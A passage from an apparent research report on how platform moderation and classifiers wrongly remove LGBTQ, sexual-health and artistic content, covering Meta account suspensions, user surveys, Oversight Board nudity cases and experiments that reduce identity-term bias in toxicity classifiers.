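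Performers in Paris also say that people report them systematically, according to Index on Censorship. Such reports could produce a large disparity even if a classifier treated everyone alike. Suppose 1,000 gay bars each receive 20 false reports a year, while 1,000 other bars each receive two. If 0.2% of false reports lead to a wrongful suspension, Meta will suspend 40 gay bars and four other bars. Retraining the classifier for equal accuracy would not close that gap. Meta would have to discount repeated false reports or require stronger evidence before acting on them.

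Some suspensions spread from one account to another. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, describes Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin who lost the Instagram accounts of a queer podcast and an equipment rental service because Meta had removed the Facebook account linked to them. This could have happened without a classifier flagging anything on the two Instagram accounts. When Soza Martínez followed the link to appeal, he saw a notice that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

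Stroebele Romero is certain that automated decisions are part of the cause, and refers to Meta's announcement of new AI systems. Meta (2026) said it would introduce these systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It also promised that people would continue to play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. The announcement describes Meta's plans, but it can't show which system suspended a particular bar's account. Meta says it tests the systems for bias but gives no results for any group.

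The disappearances, many of the restorations and some of Meta's stated reasons are well documented, but the cause is mostly alleged. All Out's *Hey Meta*, a petition organised with GLAAD and Repro Uncensored, blames both automated enforcement and coordinated reporting by anti-LGBTQ groups. The campaigners ask Meta for an independent investigation of both, which suggests that they can't tell how much each contributes.

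An account's restoration often means that Meta has accepted it was wrong, but the company rarely says so. Digital Rights Watch (2026) reports that scammers offer to recover accounts for up to $3,000, so a restoration doesn't always mean that Meta reviewed its original decision. Some accounts never return, and outsiders can't tell whether those broke the rules or had less publicity. Jimenez Larios (2026), in *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine*, found all these outcomes in one San Francisco neighbourhood, where some pages were back within a day.

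### What disclosure could settle

Platforms can leave out even the reason for a decision. According to The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026), Meta suspended the account of Anthem Orlando, a Florida nightclub, two days after Pride weekend in October 2026. The notice cited the Community Standards but named no post or policy, so the owner couldn't tell what to change or dispute. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) also raises due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts.

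The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts their content or accounts. The platform must identify the rule that the user broke and disclose whether it used automated means. The Act also forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

In May 2026, a group of mostly LGBTQ organisations accused Meta of breaking this law. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, joined them. Its *Letter to Meta* (2026) asks which rule each organisation violated and whether a person or a machine made the decision. Meta told Stroebele Romero that it provides reasons as the Act requires, but it didn't answer her question about whether a person always oversees appeals.

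Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public EU database. Each entry records the type of restriction, the ground for it, whether the platform detected the content automatically and whether it automated the decision. It also records whether the platform acted on a notice or on its own initiative. Researchers could use these fields to check whether most suspensions for "human exploitation" began with a user's report, or whether fully automated suspensions became more common in 2026.

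Platforms fill in their own entries in the DSA Transparency Database, so findings based on it depend on how accurately they report. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million entries from the first 100 days and found that a substantial share of the data was inconsistent. The database also omits the posts themselves and the accounts' names. A researcher can count suspensions for sexual solicitation but can't identify which suspended accounts belonged to gay bars, check whether a decision was right, or count the harmless accounts that Meta did not suspend.

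Another part of the Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They could ask for a random sample of accounts that a classifier had scored, including those it didn't flag, and have people judge the content without seeing the scores. To separate the effect of hostile reports, they would also need to know how many reports each account received and how Meta responded to each report.

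Outside researchers could measure part of the disparity without Meta's help. They could list 500 gay bars and 500 other bars of similar size in the same cities, then check every week whether each bar's Instagram page still exists. If 20 gay bars and five others lost their pages in a year, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would work best if the other bars also advertised late-night parties with scantily dressed performers, because otherwise the gap might reflect how much skin the posts show. The researchers would have to make the list before any suspensions, so that no bar was chosen because it had lost its account.

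## Surveys, interviews and workshops with affected users

A weekly check of Instagram pages could show which bars' pages had disappeared, but researchers have to ask the owners to learn which posts they decided not to write.

### Transgender, Black and conservative users

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults in autumn 2020 for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). They asked participants whether a social media site had taken down any of their content or their account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers found participants through a company that pays people to answer surveys, and recruited extra transgender people, people of colour and conservatives.

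| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | no significant difference from white | 16% |
| White | no significant difference from Black | 10% |

After controlling for age, income, politics and other traits, the researchers found that being transgender roughly tripled the odds of reporting lost content and quadrupled the odds of reporting a lost account. Being gay, lesbian, bisexual or queer made no significant difference to either, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

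The researchers didn't ask how often people posted. Suppose a site wrongly removes 1% of everyone's posts. Someone who posts 30 times a year then has a 26% chance of losing at least one post (1 − 0.99³⁰), and someone who posts 61 times has a 46% chance. So transgender people could report many more removals just because they posted twice as much. Posting frequency probably isn't the whole explanation, but the percentages can't rule that out.

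Haimson and colleagues analysed written answers from 207 transgender, Black or conservative people who had lost content or an account. Some belonged to more than one group. The table shows the share of each group who described losing certain types of content.

| Content removed | Transgender (66 people) | Black (100) | Conservative (70) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed as adult, but within the site's rules | 21% | 8% | 3% |
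| Adult, and against the rules | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| About racism or racial justice | 6% | 11% | 1% |
| Clearly false information | 3% | 3% | 20% |
| Hate speech | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black participants more often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Tumblr removed one transgender participant's selfie with tape covering their chest, although its rules allowed such photos. Another said Tumblr had removed a post about being gay as "adult content", and a third said a site had flagged videos of their cats as sexual. A conservative participant received a 30-day Facebook ban for writing that he hated LGBT people. Facebook had applied its rule correctly, though he disagreed with it.

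Two groups can therefore lose similar amounts of content while only one suffers much over-flagging. The evidence for this contrast has weaknesses. The researchers read people's descriptions of their posts, not the posts themselves, and people who lose a post have a reason to call it harmless. The researchers also say that they are all politically liberal and that this affected their analysis. The Black participants don't fit the pattern on adult content, since slightly more of them lost posts that broke the rules than posts that followed them.

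In another grey-area case, Facebook removed a transgender participant's post saying "Men are trash", which referred to their own sexual assault. Facebook's hate speech systems had traditionally treated attacks on men like attacks on any other group, so the removal may have been correct under a rule the participant had good reason to dislike.

### Sexual-health organisations

Advocacy groups have run most of the surveys of sexual-health organisations. The Center for Intimacy Justice, an American group, surveyed 159 non-profits, creators, sex educators and businesses. According to Thomas (2025), writing for the EFF, 63% had lost content on Meta's platforms and 55% on TikTok. Health Tech World's *The femtech companies taking on Big Tech over digital censorship* reports that Meta had rejected advertisements from 84% of the businesses, and Google from 66% of all respondents.

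A rejected advertisement isn't necessarily an error, because platforms have stricter rules for advertisements than for ordinary posts. If those rules ban a product, the seller's complaint is about the policy. Heise's *Digital censorship of intimate health* describes a case from the same survey in which a platform deleted a post on clitoral anatomy while advertisements for Viagra ran freely. A fairer test would submit two equally explicit advertisements, one for a women's health product and one for a men's.

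CensHERship, a British campaign, found a still higher rate. Of the 95 brands, creators, charities, health professionals and consumers it surveyed, 95% reported at least one problem, according to Health Tech World. People who have had no problems have little reason to fill in the survey form, which is titled *Have you experienced women's health and sexual wellbeing content being censored on social media?* The organisers ask people to share it so that they can "collect as many examples as possible".

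Suppose 1,000 people see the form and 200 of them have had a problem. If 90 of those 200 respond, along with five of the other 800, about 95% of responses will report a problem, even though the true rate among people who saw the form is 20%. *Women's voices are being silenced on social media*, an Irish Examiner article by one of the campaigners, nevertheless gives the campaign's figure as 95% of women's health creators.

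The abortion rights group Reproaction (2023) found that nearly half of the surveyed groups that paid for advertising had problems with it. The charity MSI Reproductive Choices says Meta rejected or removed its advertisements in six countries, including Ghana and Vietnam, for vague reasons such as "sensitive content". MSI also says Google prevented its team in Ghana from using the term "pregnancy options" when planning campaigns.

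Buckley (2025) reviewed nearly 100 cases that people had submitted to an EFF campaign about abortion content. In almost every case, the content broke none of the platform's stated rules. When Meta removed content, it most often cited its policy on selling drugs, rather than one on nudity or sex. A more accurate NSFW classifier would not have saved the posts removed for that reason. Ortutay (2025) reports that Meta and other companies say their abortion policies haven't changed, and that experts blame over-enforcement.

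### What users can and can't know

Affected users can report harms that don't show up in counts of deleted posts or suspended accounts. A sex educator told the EFF that Instagram didn't suggest her account to people searching for it until they had typed her full username. Users call it shadowbanning when a platform makes someone harder to find without telling them.

Users are much less reliable about causes. Mayworm and colleagues describe how people develop "folk theories" to explain removals that a platform hasn't explained. These theories can be right, but a post may also reach fewer people because it is dull or because the platform has changed its recommendations for everyone. In the survey by Haimson and colleagues, 68% of those who lost content thought the platform had removed it, and 23% blamed a user acting as a moderator. Some participants may have blamed Reddit for removals by its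 volunteer moderators.

Users' belief that a platform is biased is also weak evidence that it is. Conservative and transgender participants both often thought that platforms were against their own group. All three groups were about equally likely to say that a site had left up similar content by other people.

### Self-censorship and "seggs"

The study of Twitter's switch to automation couldn't show whether LGBTQ users had avoided reclaimed words or Twitter had removed the tweets containing them. Researchers can ask users directly in a survey. In CensHERship's survey, 53% of creators, health brands and health professionals said they now censored themselves, according to DIGIT. The campaigner who wrote in the Irish Examiner says these respondents either avoided women's health altogether or severely restricted how they talked about it. The 53% figure has the same selection problem as the campaign's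 other figures.

The best-known workaround is coded spelling, such as "seggs" for "sex". It gets past a simple word list, and a trained classifier may miss it because the spelling was too rare in its training data. The workaround may stop working, because a platform can add "seggs" to the list or train a new classifier on posts that use it.

Disguising words also creates problems for readers. A teenager who searches for "sex education" may not find a video labelled "seggs education", and someone learning English may not understand it. Heise reports that companies' edits to their own posts often make them less medically accurate. Tech.eu's *Stop censoring our bodies* (2025) reports that more than 190 leaders in women's health technology signed an open letter refusing to disguise words, which said "We will not replace vagina with 'V-word'".

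It isn't clear how well such tactics work. One interviewee told Devex that replacing images with aubergine or banana emojis didn't help. Buckley advises people posting about abortion to consider limiting commonly flagged words, but also to be as clear as possible, because a vague phrase like "we can help you get what you need" might look like an offer of drugs and get the post removed.

Self-censorship can also make a bad filter look better. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 10% of sex education posts, and users would normally publish 1,000 of them. If users hold back 600, wrong removals fall from 100 to 40. The platform would receive fewer complaints even though its filter was no more accurate.

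### Queer artists using GPT-4 and DALL-E 3

For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in early 2024. They logged the artists' prompts and held online workshops over five weeks.

DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 image prompts, or 19%. Nobody judged which prompts were harmless, so this isn't a false positive rate. The figure also depends heavily on a few people's habits, because one artist made about a third of all the attempts, and nearly three quarters of the attempts used a prompt that someone entered more than once.

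One artist wanted a picture of Oedipus and the Sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau. DALL-E 3 rejected the prompt twice, then accepted it unchanged. The artist suspected that the filter was checking the finished image for bare breasts, which would explain why the result changed. Another artist entered the word "intimacy" 24 times. The system rejected five attempts, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. Removing the filter might not have fixed that, because the generator may rarely draw same-sex couples unless asked.

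Taylor and colleagues also looked for words associated with rejection. "Female" was one, while "male" was associated with acceptance, which fits the artists' impression that pictures of women were harder to get. But the statistical model included 2,088 words, almost as many as there were attempts, and repeated prompts could give one person's project a lot of influence. The words associated with rejection also included "condensed", "milk" and several words about the police.

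Some of the artists objected to the rules themselves. One who makes homoerotic art asked GPT-4 for poetry and thought the result sounded like "the most closeted poet I've ever read". He asked for something more explicit, and the model refused. That refusal isn't over-flagging if the rules forbid erotica, but he objected to a standard of "safe for work" that leaves out much of queer life, and he asked who had defined it. The artists had fewer complaints when they used the models for office tasks such as cover letters.

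### A community audit of a sexual-content classifier

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where the question of who writes the definition also came up. Sixteen queer people attending an AI conference in 2025 examined four imaginary systems. Four of the participants examined a classifier that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media.

The group had 30 minutes to list possible harms at each stage, from defining the problem to evaluating the finished system. They thought defining the problem mattered most, because someone has to decide what "sexually explicit" means before anyone collects data or trains a model. They also worried that creators who can't see the definition will censor themselves. They wanted a way for communities to report wrong flags and get a prompt response.

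The argument about definitions is sound, because testing a classifier against a company's definition can't show whether the definition is fair. But the workshop is weak evidence that affected users in general would reach the same conclusion. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI. They were given a scenario in which the system treated queer creators unequally, and the worksheet prompted them to ask who had decided that the problem needed solving.

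Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheet may have led the groups to similar answers. They didn't compare the workshop with a technical audit, so they can't show that it found anything an audit would miss. A useful next step would be to ask people without technical training to classify the same set of pictures using a real platform's definitions. That would show where participants disagreed with the company and, as with reclaimed slurs, how much they disagreed with each other.

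### Fewer removals and stronger action against abuse

Many people who complain about over-flagging also want platforms to remove more abuse. Some of Haimson and colleagues' transgender participants said that Twitter had punished them for answering transphobic users while leaving those users' accounts alone. MSI Reproductive Choices complains that platforms reject its health advertisements but leave up abuse of local clinics and false claims about abortion.

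In *Drawing from justice theories to support targets of online harassment*, Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020) asked 573 Americans what should happen after someone is harassed online. Respondents favoured removing the abusive content and banning the harasser, and disliked mediation, though preferences varied with identity. NOW's *Online Abuse of Women Escalating* reports a survey in which women who had experienced harassment were much more likely to censor themselves or stop taking part online. Loosening a filter could therefore help some users speak but expose others to abuse that drives them away.

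GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of LGBTQ adults in the United States by the organisation LGBT Tech. In the survey, 71% worried about AI bias in content moderation, and 65% hoped that AI would improve moderation tools that protect LGBTQ users. If the same people answered both questions, at least 36% held both views (71 + 65 − 100).

GLAAD's position is "Moderate hate, not identity". It wants companies to keep people involved in moderation, update their tools as new slurs appear, and detect campaigns of false reports without suppressing legitimate LGBTQ posts. It also asks them to improve LGBTQ representation in training data, give researchers access to data, and pay civil society groups for their expertise. These are an advocacy group's recommendations, not findings about what works.

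GLAAD also wants companies to avoid collecting or guessing users' sexual orientation or gender identity unless users opt in. This protects people in countries that criminalise homosexuality, but makes it harder to measure whether a filter makes more mistakes about gay users. A company could audit its filter with volunteers who share this information, but their experiences may differ from those of people who don't want a platform to know they are gay.

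## Exceptions for health, education and art

Many of the removed health and art posts that people complain about were allowed under a context exception, a policy clause that permits otherwise banned content for health, education, art or news. A reviewer can apply the clause by working out a post's purpose, but a trained classifier relies only on the labelled examples it was trained on.

### What Meta and YouTube allow

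Meta's nudity policy starts with a ban and then lists contexts that soften or lift it. The table shows how the current version treats adults' bodies.

| Context | Visible female nipples | Visible genitals |
|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding | Allowed | No exception |
| Protest | Allowed | No exception |
| Health, including childbirth, self-examination and mastectomy | Warning label | Warning label |
| Gender confirmation surgery | Warning label, adults only | Warning label, adults only |
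| Famine, genocide or war crimes | Warning label, adults only | Warning label, adults only |
| Paintings and sculptures that focus on nudity | Warning label, adults only | Warning label, adults only |

Meta's art exception covers only "real-world art". Meta groups digital images with photographs, even when the images don't look realistic. Read literally, the policy lets an artist post a photograph of a nude painted on canvas but not the same nude drawn on a tablet. Meta shows drawings of explicit sexual activity in a health context only to adults, so a sex education diagram could stay up but be hidden from teenagers.

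Meta bans nudity in advertisements even where ordinary posts may show it, with limited exceptions for art and health. Meta's *Adult content* gives a nude statue as an example of an acceptable advertisement and "artistic implied nudity" as an unacceptable one.

YouTube gives more weight to the purpose of the content. Its *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* bans nudity "meant for sexual gratification", but may allow sexual content that is mainly educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. A documentary on breast cancer can show bare breasts, but a user can't post clips from it to arouse viewers. Footage of breastfeeding, childbirth or surgery doesn't automatically qualify, because nudity shown out of context may fall outside the exception.

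These rules have changed over time. The exceptions quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nudity ban on YouTube?* (2010) covered educational, documentary and scientific content but didn't mention art. YouTube's *An update to our policies on nudity and sexual content* (2022) was more permissive about nudity in scripted works. Naidu reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (2025) that YouTube later expanded its criteria.

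### A breast cancer post in Brazil

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It included eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a nudity classifier found and removed the post without human involvement.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, explicitly allowed images of nipples for "breast cancer awareness", and the same standard applied on Instagram. But the removal notice quoted Instagram's separate guidelines, which mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not breast cancer awareness. Anyone who read only those guidelines would have thought the removal was correct.

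The user appealed, but the pandemic had reduced Facebook's review capacity, and it is unclear whether a person reviewed the appeal. Facebook learned of the mistake only when the Board took the case. It restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended, and argued that the Board no longer had anything to decide. The Board disagreed and overturned the removal in January 2021.

The Board said the mistake happened because the system failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* denies this and says its models do take text in pictures into account. It attributes the mistake to a shortage of examples, because posts about breast cancer are rare compared with nudity that breaks the rules.

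Suppose a training set contains 100,000 pictures of bare breasts, of which 100 are about cancer awareness. A model that flags all of them is still right 99.9% of the time, so learning the exception would barely improve its accuracy.

Meta improved its detection of breast cancer text and developed a classifier for health content. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* says the text improvements, in place since July 2021, helped send 2,500 posts to human review between February 25 and March 27, 2023, that Meta's systems would previously have removed. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) cites a different figure from Meta, 1,000 posts between March 21 and April 18 of that year.

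That is roughly 80 posts a day in one period and 35 in the other, and neither source explains the difference. Neither includes the number of posts reviewers left up, so we can't treat either figure as a count of posts saved from removal.

Mistakes continued after these changes. Meta removed 15 breast cancer posts that users in 11 countries had published in October and November 2024. Six had illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four were photographs with captions about people's own experience of the disease. Meta restored all 15 after the Board asked about them.

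Meta has made similar mistakes with other health material. It removed a video on breast self-examination (Oversight Board, *Breast Self-Exam*) and educational posts about ovulation (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *Educational posts about ovulation*, 2024). It also removed drawings on checking for testicular cancer that had been on Facebook for five years, and the Oversight Board couldn't establish why (*Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics*).

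Cases like these show how an exception can fail, but not how often it does. The Board uses this type of decision only when Meta has already admitted an error, so all 15 posts were mistakes. They could have come from a total of a hundred breast cancer posts or a hundred thousand.

In 2021 the Board recommended that Meta continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. Meta said it already did this, but the Board says Meta never published evidence of it. Meta's overall precision figures now come from a similar check, but they don't show health posts separately.

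### Two posts about top surgery

The Oversight Board's 2023 decision about a transgender and non-binary couple raising money for top surgery shows that human review can fail too. The decision describes how each of the couple's two posts was removed.

| Stage | 2021 post, nipples covered with tape | 2022 post, nipples covered with hands |
|---|---|---|
| Automated systems | Rated it unlikely to break the rules | Flagged it twice; reviewers cleared it both times |
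| User reports | Three, for pornography and self-harm; reviewers cleared it | Two; Meta's systems closed both without human review |
| Removal | A reviewer removed it after a fourth report | A reviewer removed it after a third automated flag |
| Appeal | Reviewers didn't restore it | Reviewers didn't restore it |

The reviewers removed both posts for sexual solicitation, and Meta couldn't explain why they thought that rule applied. So much time had passed that Meta also couldn't say which policies all the automated systems were enforcing.

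The Board pointed out that repeated reviews make a wrongful removal more likely. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, and their mistakes are independent, four reviews give it about a 19% chance of removal (1 − 0.95⁴). Ten reviews raise that to 40%. Hostile users can exploit this by reporting a post until a reviewer wrongly removes it. A platform could reduce the risk by requiring new evidence before it reopens a post that reviewers have already cleared.

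The nudity rules were also very hard to apply. Meta's internal guidance added at least 18 factors about nipples and the exceptions for them. When the context was unclear, reviewers had to apply the stricter rules for women to anyone who looked female. They had to allow images of nipples in an explicitly non-binary context, but remove images of the nipples of a trans woman with breast implants unless there was a scar over the nipple. For mastectomies, "scarring" included the area where the breast had been, even if no scar was visible.

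The Board argued that these rules forced reviewers to guess people's sex and gender from appearance and incomplete information. It also considered the policy contradictory because it presumes that women's breasts are sexual but has a growing list of situations in which they aren't. It said Meta could achieve its aims with fewer removals by using age limits and warning screens.

Board members disagreed about whether to abandon sex-based rules. Some wanted the same nudity rule for everyone. Others supported that in principle but doubted that Meta could then deal with intimate images shared without consent. A third group thought human rights law permits distinctions by sex if they have reasonable and objective grounds. The Board's recommendation therefore doesn't specify what Meta should allow.

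Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo* says the company would implement all three of the Board's recommendations "in part". Meta promised an internal review of its nudity policy instead of the full human rights impact assessment the Board wanted. It argued that allowing all nudity could expose more people to nonconsensual sharing and outing, and that women and non-binary people might suffer most.

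Meta also said it had updated the policy more than 13 times in five years, which had produced much of the detail the Board found confusing. It changed the policy again in May 2025, replacing "uncovered female nipples" with "visible female nipples" and adding restrictions for users under 18.

### Four ways to apply an exception

A platform can write an exception into its definition of a violation, as Meta does for breastfeeding. This works well for a photograph of a baby at the breast because the picture itself shows why it is allowed.

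An exception helps only in the situations the policy lists. In July 2024, an Instagram user who appeared to be a visitor to Namibia posted a photograph of two bare-chested Himba women in traditional dress. According to the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), a classifier removed it and a human reviewer confirmed the removal. Both followed the written rule, which had no exception for indigenous custom. The Board asked Meta to publish one, but the current policy still doesn't include it.

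Another method is to add a second classifier that judges context. If it recognises health material, the system can send a picture to a reviewer even if the nudity score is high enough for automatic removal. This suits the Brazilian post, which had a title and labelled symptoms. It can fail when someone adds the words "breast cancer" to pornography, which Meta says people do to evade its systems.

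The order of a filter's checks also affects whether it can make exceptions. The VModA system from Bao and colleagues describes a picture in words, extracts any text in it and compares the results with a platform's rules. It analyzes the picture's meaning more deeply only if this first check finds no violation. The deeper analysis can therefore catch hidden pornography but can't clear a medical picture that the first check has flagged. By contrast, when YouTube finds a violation, it then looks for context that might excuse it.

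Platforms can also let human reviewers decide on exceptions. In a description that includes figures from late 2020, YouTube said its systems removed videos classified with high confidence as violations and sent the rest to reviewers, who could grant exceptions. Gizmodo Australia quotes YouTube as saying that it may be harder for a model to distinguish a Hitler speech from a documentary that includes the speech but condemns the Nazis.

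In April 2026, YouTube still said that "our content reviewers" assess exceptions, but by July the same page said "we" do. Models may now be used to assess some exceptions, though one changed phrase is weak evidence of that.

Human reviewers correctly cleared the couple's 2021 post after the first three reports, but review failed for a video that an Indian news organisation posted in November 2025. The video shows a woman confronting a man who is groping her on a bus. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment*, reviewers and policy specialists all judged that the video broke the rules on sexual exploitation. Those rules had an exception for raising awareness, which only specialists could apply.

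Meta restored the video after the Board took the case, but added a warning screen, which automatically stops its systems from recommending a post. The Board objected that this undermines an exception meant to help people raise awareness.

The remaining option is a list of trusted accounts. Meta's "cross-check" program, for example, gives extra review to posts from selected accounts. In principle, such a list suits a hospital that publishes the same self-examination diagram every October, because the platform has to verify the hospital only once.

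In the Board's cases on indigenous nudity, however, Meta left up a photograph of a bare-chested Karo woman from Ethiopia that a listed German newspaper had posted with an article about Mayan parenting. Meta assumed that a news outlet would have got her consent. Most Board members thought Meta should have removed the picture because it misrepresented her and her culture.

Being on the list for extra review didn't always help. Meta removed a picture of Yanomami women posted by a Brazilian political party that was on the list, and the party got it back by asking a personal contact at the company. The person who posted the Himba photograph wasn't on the list. YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* says the company applies its policies consistently regardless of the speaker.

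### Pornography posing as education

The main objection to generous exceptions is that pornography sellers will pretend to be educators or artists. Meta reports that people have used cancer terms to confuse its systems, so this does happen, but Meta doesn't say how often.

Even if only a small share of pornographic posts include a health-related phrase, they can outnumber the genuine health posts that include it. Suppose users post 1,000 pictures of bare breasts for cancer awareness and a million as pornography. The phrase "breast cancer" appears with 80% of the awareness pictures and 1% of the pornographic ones. A filter that allowed every picture with the phrase would save 800 awareness posts but let through 10,000 pornographic ones. Meta is therefore right that it can't allow nudity in every post that mentions breast cancer.

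But the platform could still use the phrase to decide which pictures to send to a reviewer. In this example, reviewers would look at 10,800 pictures rather than a million. The platform could also look for features that are harder to fake than a phrase in a caption, such as a chart of symptoms, because pornography laid out that way would lose much of its appeal. This would help the illustrated posts from 2024 more than the survivors' own photographs, which would probably still need a reviewer.

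The most harmful misuse of these exceptions would be to pass off an intimate image shared without consent as art or education. The Oversight Board said Meta should fight that abuse through its policies on sexual exploitation instead of over-enforcing the nudity policy. Meta's moderation can also be too lenient. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns a video that Meta had left up for adults, a decision the Board overturned in June 2026.

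A post can have more than one purpose. In the bus harassment decision, the Board noted that shocking material can bring creators followers and income. One of the two videos came from a self-described journalist in Brazil whose profile invited people to advertise on the page. The video could have been both a sincere warning and a way to attract business, so a test based on a post's one true purpose may have no clear answer.

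The usual reply to the misuse objection, that narrow exceptions demand proof small educators and artists can't supply, is only partly true of YouTube. YouTube asks creators to explain who or what a video shows, or why certain material is there, and a narrator can usually do that in a sentence or two. An official age rating can also help, but an amateur filmmaker is unlikely to have one. YouTube doesn't guarantee an exception even to creators who provide context.

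Meta's handling of indigenous nudity supports the reply better. Meta presumed consent when a newspaper published the Karo woman's picture, but not when a private individual posted the Himba photograph. Yet the Himba women were looking directly at the camera, and other pictures in the same post showed them with that person. Meta seems to have given more weight to the newspaper's status than to this evidence of consent.

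Sexual health groups also told the Board about problems with Meta's moderation. Nine of the 12 organisations that researcher Joanna Williams interviewed said the moderation had harmed them. ACON, an Australian HIV organisation, said it now chose its words to avoid removal rather than to best reach its audience.

But the Brazilian user had already supplied the proof in the title and the labels on the photographs. The 15 posts from 2024 also included health instructions, captions or hashtags that made their purpose clear. Asking these users for more proof would have added work without fixing the problem, which was that nobody at Meta had correctly applied the exception to their posts.

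The Board proposed guaranteeing human review when users appeal automated nudity removals. Meta declined, saying reviewers already handle most appeals. Human reviewers had upheld the removals of the two top surgery posts and the Himba photograph, so the guarantee would help only if reviewers understood the exceptions and had the authority to apply them.

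## Experiments that try to repair classifiers

Exceptions and appeals deal with wrong flags after a classifier has made them. Researchers have also tried to build classifiers that make fewer wrong flags, mostly to detect toxic text. Some experiments change how a model learns, some change whose judgement it learns to predict, and others change how a platform uses the scores. A fair test of any repair counts the abuse that the repaired classifier misses as well as its wrong flags.

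### Making identity words matter less

Jigsaw first tried to repair Perspective by adding harmless text containing words such as "gay" to the training data. In 2019, it invited outsiders to improve on this in a public competition, using about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. According to Borkan and colleagues, raters had called 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people and 21% of those that mentioned transgender people. The competition data therefore had the kind of imbalance that had misled Perspective. Jigsaw ranked entrants by a score that combined the overall AUC with AUCs for each identity group. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold a website sets for removing comments, so a high rank didn't show how many harmless comments about gay people a website would remove.

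Counterfactual logit pairing, from Garg and colleagues, penalises a model during training if swapping one identity term for another changes its output. Training looks for the model with the lowest value of

Σ J(f(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ |g(*x*) − g(*x*′)|.

Here *x* is a comment, *y* is the label human raters gave it, and f(*x*) is the model's estimate of the probability that the comment is toxic. J measures how far that estimate is from the label, so the first sum is the ordinary training error. In the second sum, *x*′ is the same comment with a different identity term, chosen at random, and g gives the log-odds of the model's estimate. If the swap doesn't change the estimate, g(*x*) − g(*x*′) is zero. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight the second sum gets relative to the first.

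Before the repair, the model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. In log-odds, these scores are about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. With λ at 1, the swap penalty for this pair is 7.8, twice the ordinary error of 3.9 for misscoring the first sentence. With λ at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.4. After training with λ at 5, both sentences scored 0.14.

Garg and colleagues trained their models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and used 35 identity terms for the swaps. Swapping these terms in short harmless comments from another forum changed the original model's score by 0.140 on average. With λ at 1, the average change was 0.007. For terms left out of the training swaps, the average change fell only from 0.091 to 0.084, so the repair did little for words the developers hadn't listed.

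The overall AUC stayed at about 0.96, but the repaired models caught less abuse that mentioned an identity group. With λ at 5, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, the identity term was part of what made the comment toxic. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult, while "That's so straight" isn't. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve this, because the model learned to treat the terms alike in toxic comments too.

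Garg and colleagues also tried replacing every listed identity term with the same placeholder. Swapping one listed term for another then no longer changed the score, but the model gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, it would pass a test of equal treatment but wrongly flag both sentences.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, directly penalised a model for relying on identity words. They measured how much hiding one of these words changed the hate score, averaged over different neighbouring words, and added the square of that change to the training error. The model could still use "black" in combination with its context, but the word alone was supposed to contribute nothing to the score.

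The researchers trained this model on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They then tested it on 12,500 New York Times texts that contained at least one of 25 identity words, assuming that these texts were harmless. The share of news texts wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 10%, and the share of hateful Gab posts caught rose from 67% to 69%.

The repair reduced the model's mistakes on news, but precision fell from 70% to 64% on Gab posts, the kind of text it had learned from. The test set had 372 hateful posts and 1,214 harmless ones, so these averages imply that the model wrongly flagged about 143 Gab posts after the repair, compared with 107 before. With a weaker penalty, the model avoided nearly all of that increase but still flagged 17% of the news texts.

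The penalty also made other words more influential, including "infection" and "prostitute". That may help detect hate on Gab, but a leaflet for sex workers about sexually transmitted infections could contain both words. Kennedy and colleagues didn't test health material, and they pooled the results for all 25 identity words, so we can't tell whether the penalty helped as much with "gay" as with "Muslim".

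### Dialect and relabelling

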